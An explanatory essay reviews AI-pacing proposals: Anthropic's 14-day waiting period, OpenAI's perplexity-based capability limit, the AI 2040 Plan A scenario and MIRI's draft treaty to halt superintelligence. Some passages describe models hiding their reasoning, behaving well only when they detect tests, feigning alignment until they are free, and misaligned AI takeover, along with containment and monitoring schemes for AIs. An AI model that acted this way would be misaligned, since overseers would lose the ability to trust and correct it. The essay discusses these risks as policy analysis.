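Anthropic adopted a shorter waiting period on its own, which Amodei called an experiment. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei said the period could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

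Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, which was meant to improve security and alignment. He said the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

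Outsiders can't check either commitment. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start pre-training, and that the company decides which jobs count as safety work under the 14-day rule. Amodei wrote that an evaluator could judge which jobs qualify, but he did not name anyone to check compliance or publish a log. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had told prospective investors in October that it was putting off pre-training a new model for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

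### What the days add up to

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds the 14-day offer absurdly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that nothing useful to the next model happens during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous to Anthropic.

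By the same calculation, six of the waits that Amodei wants Congress to impose would total 360 days at 60 days each, or 540 at 90 days each. In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. Even if the waits add up in full, the 60-day waits would fall five days short of a year, and the 90-day waits would provide about a year and a half.

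The waiting periods probably won't delay development by their full combined length, because researchers can keep working with the last model that completed its wait. The developer loses only the extra help the new model would have given. Gould and Bostock estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate, and Lifland used his group's modelling to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones.

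| Wait after each new model | Six waits added in full | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 360 to 540 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

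These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent. Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of very wide distributions. He also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. But the delays are small because using slightly older AI slows researchers less than having to stop would, and that doesn't depend on the details of the model.

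That is also why Lifland is unimpressed by Anthropic's postponed pre-training. In his model, the postponement delays dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues. He suspects this is a slight underestimate. He values the 14-day wait more, partly because it lets a company practise a procedure it may later have to follow for longer.

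Häggström also objects that Anthropic could adopt the 60 to 90 day waiting period now, without waiting for a law or for its rivals. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. Amodei would presumably answer that a company that falls behind loses its influence over the others. Whether that justifies waiting for a law depends on how much influence Anthropic has. Lifland's estimates suggest that the longer wait would set Anthropic back only a couple of months.

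### What has to happen during the wait

A waiting period is a gate that opens after a set time. It gives people time to find problems, but a developer that learned nothing during it could still go ahead. In 2023, Amodei saw little use for a pause because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants the time for running operations more carefully, aligning models with human values, testing them, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

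Two weeks may be too short to find some flaws. Suppose a model has a flaw that appears at random about once in 50 days of realistic use. Testers running one trial would see it within 14 days about 24% of the time (1 − e^(−14/50)), within 60 days about 70% of the time, and within 90 days about 83%. Running ten trials side by side raises the 14-day figure to about 94%, so a company with enough computers can make up for a short wait. But parallel trials don't help with a flaw that develops only after a month of continuous work, for instance as a model accumulates memories.

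annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, makes the same point about long tasks, memory and swarms of agents, and suggests that the wait should lengthen as models improve. Her version starts at perhaps 10 days and may rise to 90. Before the clock starts, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, so that it can't later substitute a different model. Until the period ends, staff may use that version only for safety testing, though they may continue training it. She decided against blocking the next round of training as well, because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and because they would accumulate untried improvements that they could apply all at once when the block ended. An auditor could approve early use in an emergency, for example if a newly repaired model were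 needed to counter a harmful one.

Her proposal covers the dates and the identity of the model, which Anthropic's pledge leaves to Anthropic, but not what happens if the tests go badly. During the FDA's 30-day wait before new drug trials, reviewers can impose a hold. Amodei's speed limit would work in much the same way if Congress passed it together with the power to block models. With only the speed limit, the developer could continue on day 61 or day 91 regardless of what it had found.

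### OpenAI's limit on how smart superintelligence becomes

OpenAI proposed two principles for standards that all leading developers would share. The more unusual one is to set evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company argues that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods increases and as people become more capable. The other principle is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants this to apply to everyone so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage, as it says it was during its September pause.

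The gates that AI companies had adopted before let a developer continue if it made its system safe enough. OpenAI's limit on relative intelligence might require a developer to stop even if its system is aligned, because the purpose is to keep people in charge of the future, whatever the system's intentions. The principle describes part of an end state. OpenAI says it also wants many companies to succeed, with no single winner, and would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

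However, OpenAI gives no number for the limit and doesn't say who would enforce it. It says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't name a body to make that decision. Altman called the idea high-level and said its details "will matter a lot". The two principles could also turn out to be the same. If the limit rises whenever developers become more confident in their safeguards, then demonstrating safeguards also raises the limit, and the end state changes as the technology advances. The limit would be a separate constraint only if some part of it held even after every safety test had been passed, and OpenAI doesn't say which part would.

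The first threshold is more definite. OpenAI thinks the criteria for passing it should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can see what a model is doing and why. Many current checks rely on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the main methods of checking alignment to keep getting worse, and models to get better at recognising tests. Monitorability makes sense as the first criterion because the evidence for every other safeguard becomes less reliable if a model can hide its reasons or behave well only when it detects a test. Pachocki suggests that developers stay below the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

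### Perplexity as a threshold

OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate perplexity, testers take text that was not in the model's training data and look up the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and a lower value means better predictions. For example, a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of guessing a coin toss.

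In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's scores on its own internal code. The middle column shows them as the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
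| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Further transformative abilities that he can't predict |

Pachocki supports the measure by arguing that new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which score. A limit based on a list of known dangers would miss an unexpected one. A perplexity limit also works whether people or AI systems did the research, while a waiting period requires someone to decide whether a job counts as improving future models. He thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as early as 2027, too fast for progress in alignment and monitoring to keep up.

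He concedes four weaknesses. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft showed that companies can overcome this by cooperating. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its own base model, using OpenAI's test text and method of splitting text into tokens. That was close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Microsoft had special access to the text, and a shared test would lose its value if developers trained on it.

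Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about and leaves out progress made after pre-training. The second problem is the most serious for a safety limit, because chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increased what models could do without lowering their perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. A perplexity limit would have captured almost none of that improvement. It would also give a developer near the limit a reason to focus on later training, since those gains wouldn't count toward it.

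The last weakness is that text is never completely predictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Suppose the floor is 0.60. Improving from 0.99 to 0.94 removes about an eighth of the avoidable error (0.05 of 0.39), but improving from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of what remains. Thresholds set at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a date. Because of the weaknesses he lists, the score is currently more useful for showing the public how fast pre-training is improving than for deciding when a company must stop.

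### Whether risk can be very small without a halt

Amodei believes that the risks of AI can be made "very small" while development continues. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. Well-built AI can also help defend against careless or malicious AI. He expects good practices to spread through what he calls a race to the top. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

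He argues against stopping because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. The first two are reasons to accept some risk, and only the third supports the claim that the risk can be very small.

Mowshowitz accepts that developers' choices affect the risk and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts the larger claim, which Mowshowitz calls a theory that careful operations plus moderate caution will be enough, without arguing for it. He thinks Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, racing to the top does harm as well as good, because a company that leads in order to set an example also pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei acknowledges that being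 ahead speeds up the field, but argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

Lifland disagrees about how much time is needed. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement along the lines of his group's plan, AI 2040: Plan A. If China refused and seemed set on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. For domestic rules, he would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models whose safeguards lag. Regulators could measure computing power without first agreeing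 on what makes a model safe, though a cap would slow careful and careless developers alike.

The disagreement is about what kind of problem alignment is. If developers mostly need to apply known methods more carefully, then risk assessments, evaluators and a few months of testing could make a large difference, and Amodei's principles are well chosen. If nobody yet knows a method that will work on systems smarter than their overseers, a company could follow all five principles perfectly and still fail. Choices can change the size of a risk, but that doesn't show how small the best choices can make it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he doesn't say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

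## AI 2040: Plan A, a route to superintelligence by 2040

The agreement that Lifland would like governments to negotiate comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that he and five colleagues published on 9 July 2026. It describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. More than a dozen supplements cover topics such as chip tracking, economics and alignment. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi includes a reaction from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who doubts the plan would work as written but calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen.

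The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and the authors still fear that one of those will happen by default. They recommend Plan A instead. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to describe, in plausible detail, how they would succeed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves as the authors would expect, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

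### The end state and the case for delay

AI 2040: Plan A aims for a world in which companies in several countries have built superintelligence, the systems do what people intend, and no single party controls them. Around 2040, once people are very certain that expert-level AIs are fully aligned, governments give them the final say over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. An aligned AI would then refuse to launch nuclear missiles for someone attempting a coup, while human leaders would still decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes after this handover, because a method that works for expert-level systems may fail for smarter ones. In the scenario it follows almost at once, but Alexander attributes that to narrative convenience and thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it.

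This is more definite than anything in Anthropic's Roadmap or OpenAI's principles. It says more about who should hold power than about what they should use it for. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and expects the AIs to bargain over any conflicts.

"AI 2040: Plan A" doesn't recommend a permanent ban on superintelligence because the ban would probably collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and if a ban went the same way, the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions. Alexander gives further reasons not to wait too long. A secret project would gain on everyone who had stopped. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers might one day be enough to train a dangerous model, and inspectors couldn't watch them all. Nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which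 aligned AI might help prevent, could also happen in the meantime. He concludes that the world should get what it wants from the deal within a decade or two.

The authors compare five courses that the United States could take.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that both can verify |
| B | Sabotages rival projects, above all China's, to gain time |
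| C | Lets a responsible leading company spend its lead, perhaps 1 to 12 months, on safety |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Shuts down frontier development, which the authors respect as an option but consider less stable than Plan A |

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the odds of a "great future" at roughly 95% for ten years of Plan A carried out well, 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relies on crude caps on computing power, and 20% for Plan D. It argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than what people do during it. Researchers need to study the kind of AI that will eventually become dangerous, get as much help from AI as they safely can, and be free to choose safer methods that use more computing power. A badly run slowdown could use up the political will for a better one.

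These odds assume that governments adopt the plan, which the authors consider unlikely. They put the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 4% to 17% that the world takes this route and avoids total catastrophe.

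### The agreement and its inspectors

In the scenario, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. By then, AI has alarmed the American president, who can't slow down alone without giving China the lead. China agrees because it shares some of the fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

Neither side trusts the other, so the deal depends on controlling chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the two countries or in places they can influence. Inspectors would ensure that new chips go only to licensed buyers. To find existing chips, the governments would start with giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

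The governments would then move the chips into licensed data centres open to the other side's inspectors and fitted with monitoring equipment. Alexander reports that the equipment would take one or two years to get ready. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that all new training stops at the start, probably with checks that data centres only run existing models for users. Training resumes after long negotiations over joint rules.

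Each government would regulate its own companies and verify what the other was doing, without a single global regulator. Kokotajlo compares the work to Allied planning in the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff were in constant contact even though their governments distrusted each other. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side talking every day.

Inspectors won't find everything. A supplement estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal, or threatening to, at about 20%. Growth makes the inspectors' job harder, because if the world's stock of computing power grows a hundredfold, 0.5% of the new total equals half of the old one.

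### Open research and a shared ceiling

Companies would have to publish their training methods and what goes on in their research clusters, a rule called total research transparency. Customers' conversations would stay private, and so would the weights of the best models, which cheaters could use to start a secret project.

Publication lets outside researchers and foreign governments check whether a company's work is dangerous, and lets the public learn what values the company is training into its models. A company also has less reason to race for a better algorithm if its competitors can copy it at once. Companies that have the chips can catch up with the leaders, so AI 2040 predicts that dozens of firms across the world will reach the frontier and no small group will control the only powerful AI.

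Publication also helps cheats. The author of *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates the trade-off for three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency, in which isolated auditors publish agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security, in which isolated auditors report almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

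The figures are guesses, but they make the choice clear. Plan A accepts more leakage on the view that regulators can't make fine judgements about safety unless many outside experts look at the evidence.

In the scenario, the two governments set a ceiling on AI capabilities from the early 2030s and raise it together. Around 2035 they stop raising it, with systems roughly as good as the best human experts at almost everything. Even with the ceiling, the American economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a citizens' dividend replaces lost wages. The countries in the deal confine AI-run industry to special zones and let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year.

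### More chips, and a way to destroy them

AI 2040: Plan A would hold back software while computing power grows, because algorithms can leak but inspectors can count and guard chips. Extra chips would also let developers cover the "safety tax", the additional computing power that safer methods need. For example, a model that reasons in readable text may need far more computing power than one that reasons in an internal code people can't follow. Governments could ban models that reason in such code if developers had enough chips to manage without them.

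The deal could collapse after the world has built many more chips than it had at the start. To reduce this danger, AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, American forces would move towards the Chinese sites, and China would destroy them to prevent their capture. America would do the same in Mongolia as Chinese forces approached. Each country would keep an agreed reserve of chips elsewhere, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so that both returned to roughly their old positions. The sites are deliberately hard for their owners to defend. AI 2040 warns that distant sites could lead to a war over the data centres, or to neither side destroying them.

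### Gates along the route

Plan A contains at least six stage gates and one tripwire.

| Gate | Kind | What opens it, or sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs, from 2029 | Stage gate | Countries have declared their chips and agreed on joint rules |
| Capability ceiling, early 2030s | Stage gate, used repeatedly | Both governments accept that the next level is safe |
| New data centres | Stage gate | Fast growth brings large benefits, and both verification and mutual destruction are reliable |
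| Pause at top-expert level, about 2035 | Stage gate | Very high confidence in alignment |
| Handover to AIs, about 2040 | Stage gate | Near certainty that those AIs are fully aligned |
| Superintelligence | Stage gate | The trusted AIs judge that the method will hold for superintelligence |
| Destruction of data centres | Tripwire | One side breaks the deal, or it dissolves |

Thomas Larsen, a co-author, gives the three conditions for new data centres as the test of whether building them is a good idea. The alignment supplement by Ryan Greenblatt and Larsen, restated in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, describes the condition for the handover in more detail. The AIs must be aligned, wise and competent enough that the successors they build will be more so. Otherwise, each generation could be a little worse than the one before, and people would no longer be able to correct the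 drift.

A risk gate can do more as part of a plan than on its own. When OpenAI stopped training in September 2026, its rivals continued, and it resumed once its staff had fixed the faults they knew about. Under Plan A, the rivals would stop too. The pause would also come with a programme for meeting the release condition, including subsidies for safety research and a vast number of AI researchers, and people would have agreed beforehand on what opening the gate is for.

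A plan can also weaken a gate. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote their supplement, which they call a very rough draft, mainly for a company in Plan C. They advise the company to pause once its AIs could take over AI research and safety work if they were aligned. That is much the same gate as Plan A's, but a rival would overtake the company within 1 to 12 months, so it would have to hand over to its AIs before then, whether or not it had the evidence. They write that the plan would mean proceeding at substantial risk, and that its most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI.

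Plan A has more time, but waiting is still risky. Its deal-decline supplement gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is about 6.7% a year (1 − 0.5^0.1), and a pause that began in 2029 would have less than a one in four chance of lasting intact until 2050. The FDA can refuse a drug forever without making its own position worse, but the people guarding the 2035 gate would know that each further year made collapse more likely, which gives them a reason to accept weaker evidence. Plan A expects the yearly risk to fall as AI makes cheating easier to detect, which would ease this pressure.

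### Dry tinder

The most detailed objection is Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought. He compares the plan to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then builds flammable structures inside to study it. He calculates from Plan A's own figures that computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase is estimated to make an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid recursive self-improvement, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (625 times). Published but forbidden algorithms would add to the danger, since a cheat could start using them at once.

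Davidson doubts that mutual destruction would prevent this. The wronged country would have to detect the violation almost at once, because the explosion might be over within a few days. It would also have to destroy the sites before the cheating country copied its model elsewhere or sent troops to defend them. His greatest concern is whether the wronged country would be willing to attack. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. If America cheated, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres, because it would lose its own. The attacks would also have to destroy factories and robots, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild, so most of both economies would be lost. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, which would remove the hesitation but could make a false alarm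 ruinous.

This objection was known before AI 2040: Plan A was published, and the plan's choice of sites is meant to make destruction easier. Once the wronged country moves, the owner has a reason to destroy its own chips. But someone still has to move first, and Davidson's argument is about that decision.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that mostly endorses the plan, gives a different reply. It argues that the danger depends on how much people know about alignment when the explosion begins, and that this knowledge would grow throughout the deal. Speed matters less if the first systems are already trustworthy. Nobody knows how many years of alignment research would make up for an explosion 25 times faster. Davidson concedes that someone who already thinks extinction nearly certain loses little from a faster explosion. The objection is strongest for people who expect a slow and fairly safe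 transition by default.

His alternative is to freeze the number of chips and advance slowly through software. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy existing data centres and factories. This is a strong argument for trying software before adding chips. But his plan requires keeping algorithms out of the hands of secret projects, which is difficult if they are published. So the choice depends on whether governments would be better at guarding algorithms or at destroying chips, and they have little experience of either on this scale.

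Davidson also worries that the deal strengthens China. By 2040 the United States would hold 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. If both sides fell back on their reserves, the United States would hold 80% and China 8%, but China would keep the algorithms it had learned from. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would start a new race far closer to the United States than it is today.

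### Politics, secrecy and the calendar

Many critics say that the American or Chinese government would never agree. thezvi replies "Not with that attitude" and invites them to find something better. Greenblatt gives a better answer, that partial and badly executed versions would still help because verification and transparency are very useful by themselves. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, and one critic quoted by thezvi can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that their country is an easy target. The plan expects the cap on robots to be the hardest part to negotiate, since a limit per person would favour America and a limit based on existing numbers would favour China.

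Others reject the premise. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the scenario highly implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. thezvi accepts that anyone who agrees with Lee has good reason to reject the plan. A tripwire would be easier for sceptics to accept than Plan A, which requires reorganising the world's chip industry before any danger appears.

The openness of research draws criticism from people who are more worried than the AI Futures Project. One commenter on the project's announcement argues that freely shared discoveries have driven most progress in AI, including the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Open research might therefore produce an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, which inspections of large data centres would miss. The commenter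 wants to make spreading such knowledge a crime. Kokotajlo replies that this would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases, though he is open to it if the political will appears. Another participant points out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it in secret. A comment in *AI 2040 Plan A* adds that nobody can take back published research, which is hard to reconcile with the plan's aim of keeping the arrangement reversible.

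The dates were already tight when the scenario appeared. Kokotajlo's median forecast in July was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, a year before the deal in the story. In November he and his co-authors moved their forecasts earlier, a change thezvi welcomed in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of such automation in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which he presents as lower than the group's own estimate. The group wants the deal as early as possible and says the scenario has dates because a story needs them. But the monitoring equipment takes a year or two to prepare, so a deal in 2027 would have to begin with a cruder halt. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects slower American progress to slow Chinese developers too, because they rely heavily on American advances.

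### The missing method

"AI 2040: Plan A" needs a method for aligning AI but doesn't provide one. Astral Codex Ten describes how researchers would look for one during the pause. At first they wouldn't trust the expert-level AIs. They would keep the AIs in data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, read the AIs' written reasoning, have AIs from other companies watch everything they did, and hire people to attack the defences. Under those conditions, the AIs would help researchers make the next versions trustworthy enough to do honest work on alignment. After that, tens of billions of researcher-years of AI labour might produce systems whose good behaviour people could prove mathematically.

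Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by people alone probably wouldn't be enough. With a billion aligned, human-level AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people, he thinks a few years could plausibly be enough. But it is uncertain whether the AIs would be aligned. A capable misaligned system may realise that it is misaligned and behave well until it no longer has to, so ordinary testing can miss the failures that matter most. Soares expects people working with such AIs to settle on wrong answers and press on. He would welcome the attempt mainly because it might produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders stop.

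The pause also has to happen at a capability level where the AIs can do useful alignment research but people can still contain them. Greenblatt and Larsen name the lower and upper limits and consider the possibility that containment fails before the AIs become good enough for the handover. In that case, the plan would have no good level at which to pause.

Like Hubinger's story of responsible scaling, Plan A covers the possibility that its unsolved step stays unsolved, in this case by letting the pause continue indefinitely until alignment is solved. The 2040 date is part of the story, and missing it wouldn't entitle anyone to go ahead without solving alignment. Up to the pause in the mid-2030s, the plan is a complete route, with named actors, costs and methods that engineers could start building now.

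Beyond that point, the route depends on a discovery, and the fallback, an indefinite pause, is weaker than it looks. "AI 2040: Plan A" rejects a permanent ban because it expects any such treaty to break down, but an indefinite pause would need the same two governments to keep the same kind of promise. They would have to keep it with up to ten thousand times the computing power of 2030 and with AIs already as capable as the best human experts. Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve alignment if they carried out Plan A really well. Asked what he expects in practice, he said, "no, we are not going to solve these problems in time."

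## The proposed treaty to halt superintelligence until it can be built safely

Plan A falls back on an indefinite pause if nobody solves alignment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start with one. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, drafted the text of a treaty. It is mainly a gate that would stop AI from becoming much more capable, potentially for decades.

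The case for the treaty starts from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book co-written by Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Readers don't have to accept that claim to support a halt. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and the proposal notes that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

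### Who signs

The United States and China would lead the coalition. The authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore aims for worldwide membership.

The two countries would form an Executive Council that makes decisions only by consensus and could later admit other countries. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical rules, and either country could veto its decisions. Countries that join could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, and those that refuse could face sanctions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates signing. The proposed workaround is for Taiwan to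 declare itself bound by the treaty, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Limits on training

The authors would prefer to limit what models can do, as AI companies' thresholds do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The proposed treaty therefore limits the number of computing operations used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
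| New model, more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any other run of more than 10²² operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Up to 10²² operations | Unrestricted |

The highest limit is a tenth of the level at which Anthropic's proposed obligations for developers would begin. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. For runs in the middle band, the technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

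### Chips and research

The coalition has to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities it has declared to the technical body. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI services. Inspectors would monitor the sites with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun some of the declared work to check it. If they couldn't tell what a site was doing, the site would have to switch off its chips.

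The authors think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The authors calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴, so a secret run that large would be impractical. The limit on retraining older models would be easier to break secretly, because 16 chips would reach 10²³ operations in about ten weeks and anyone can download the weights of many older models. They accept that the technical body might have to lower the limit to eight chips, which would double the time needed but still leave secret retraining possible.

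Counting operations also becomes less useful as training methods improve. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall about 100-fold (3^4.2) in a little over four years. A training run small enough to need no approval could then match one that takes 10²⁴ operations today, and eventually a home computer would be enough.

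The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more advanced AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Countries would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Plan A, by contrast, would make companies publish their methods. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, few enough to track through intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers. They are not excited about restricting research but see no other way to keep the halt from failing.

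### Enforcement and the stages before it

Members would deny AI chips and the equipment for making them to countries outside the treaty. If someone broke the rules or tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser wouldn't have to prove intent. Gathering chips into known places would make it easier to disable them.

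The authors considered destroying the chips instead of monitoring them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild its computing power, which would give others much longer to intervene. They rejected this because it would mean giving up the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can track the chips. If they are wrong about the tracking, a country could restart quickly.

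Governments don't yet have the political will for the full treaty, so the proposal is to introduce it in stages. The first stage would include measures to build confidence and share information, and later stages would build up to the full halt as concern grows. Arms control has often developed this way, and the early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened.

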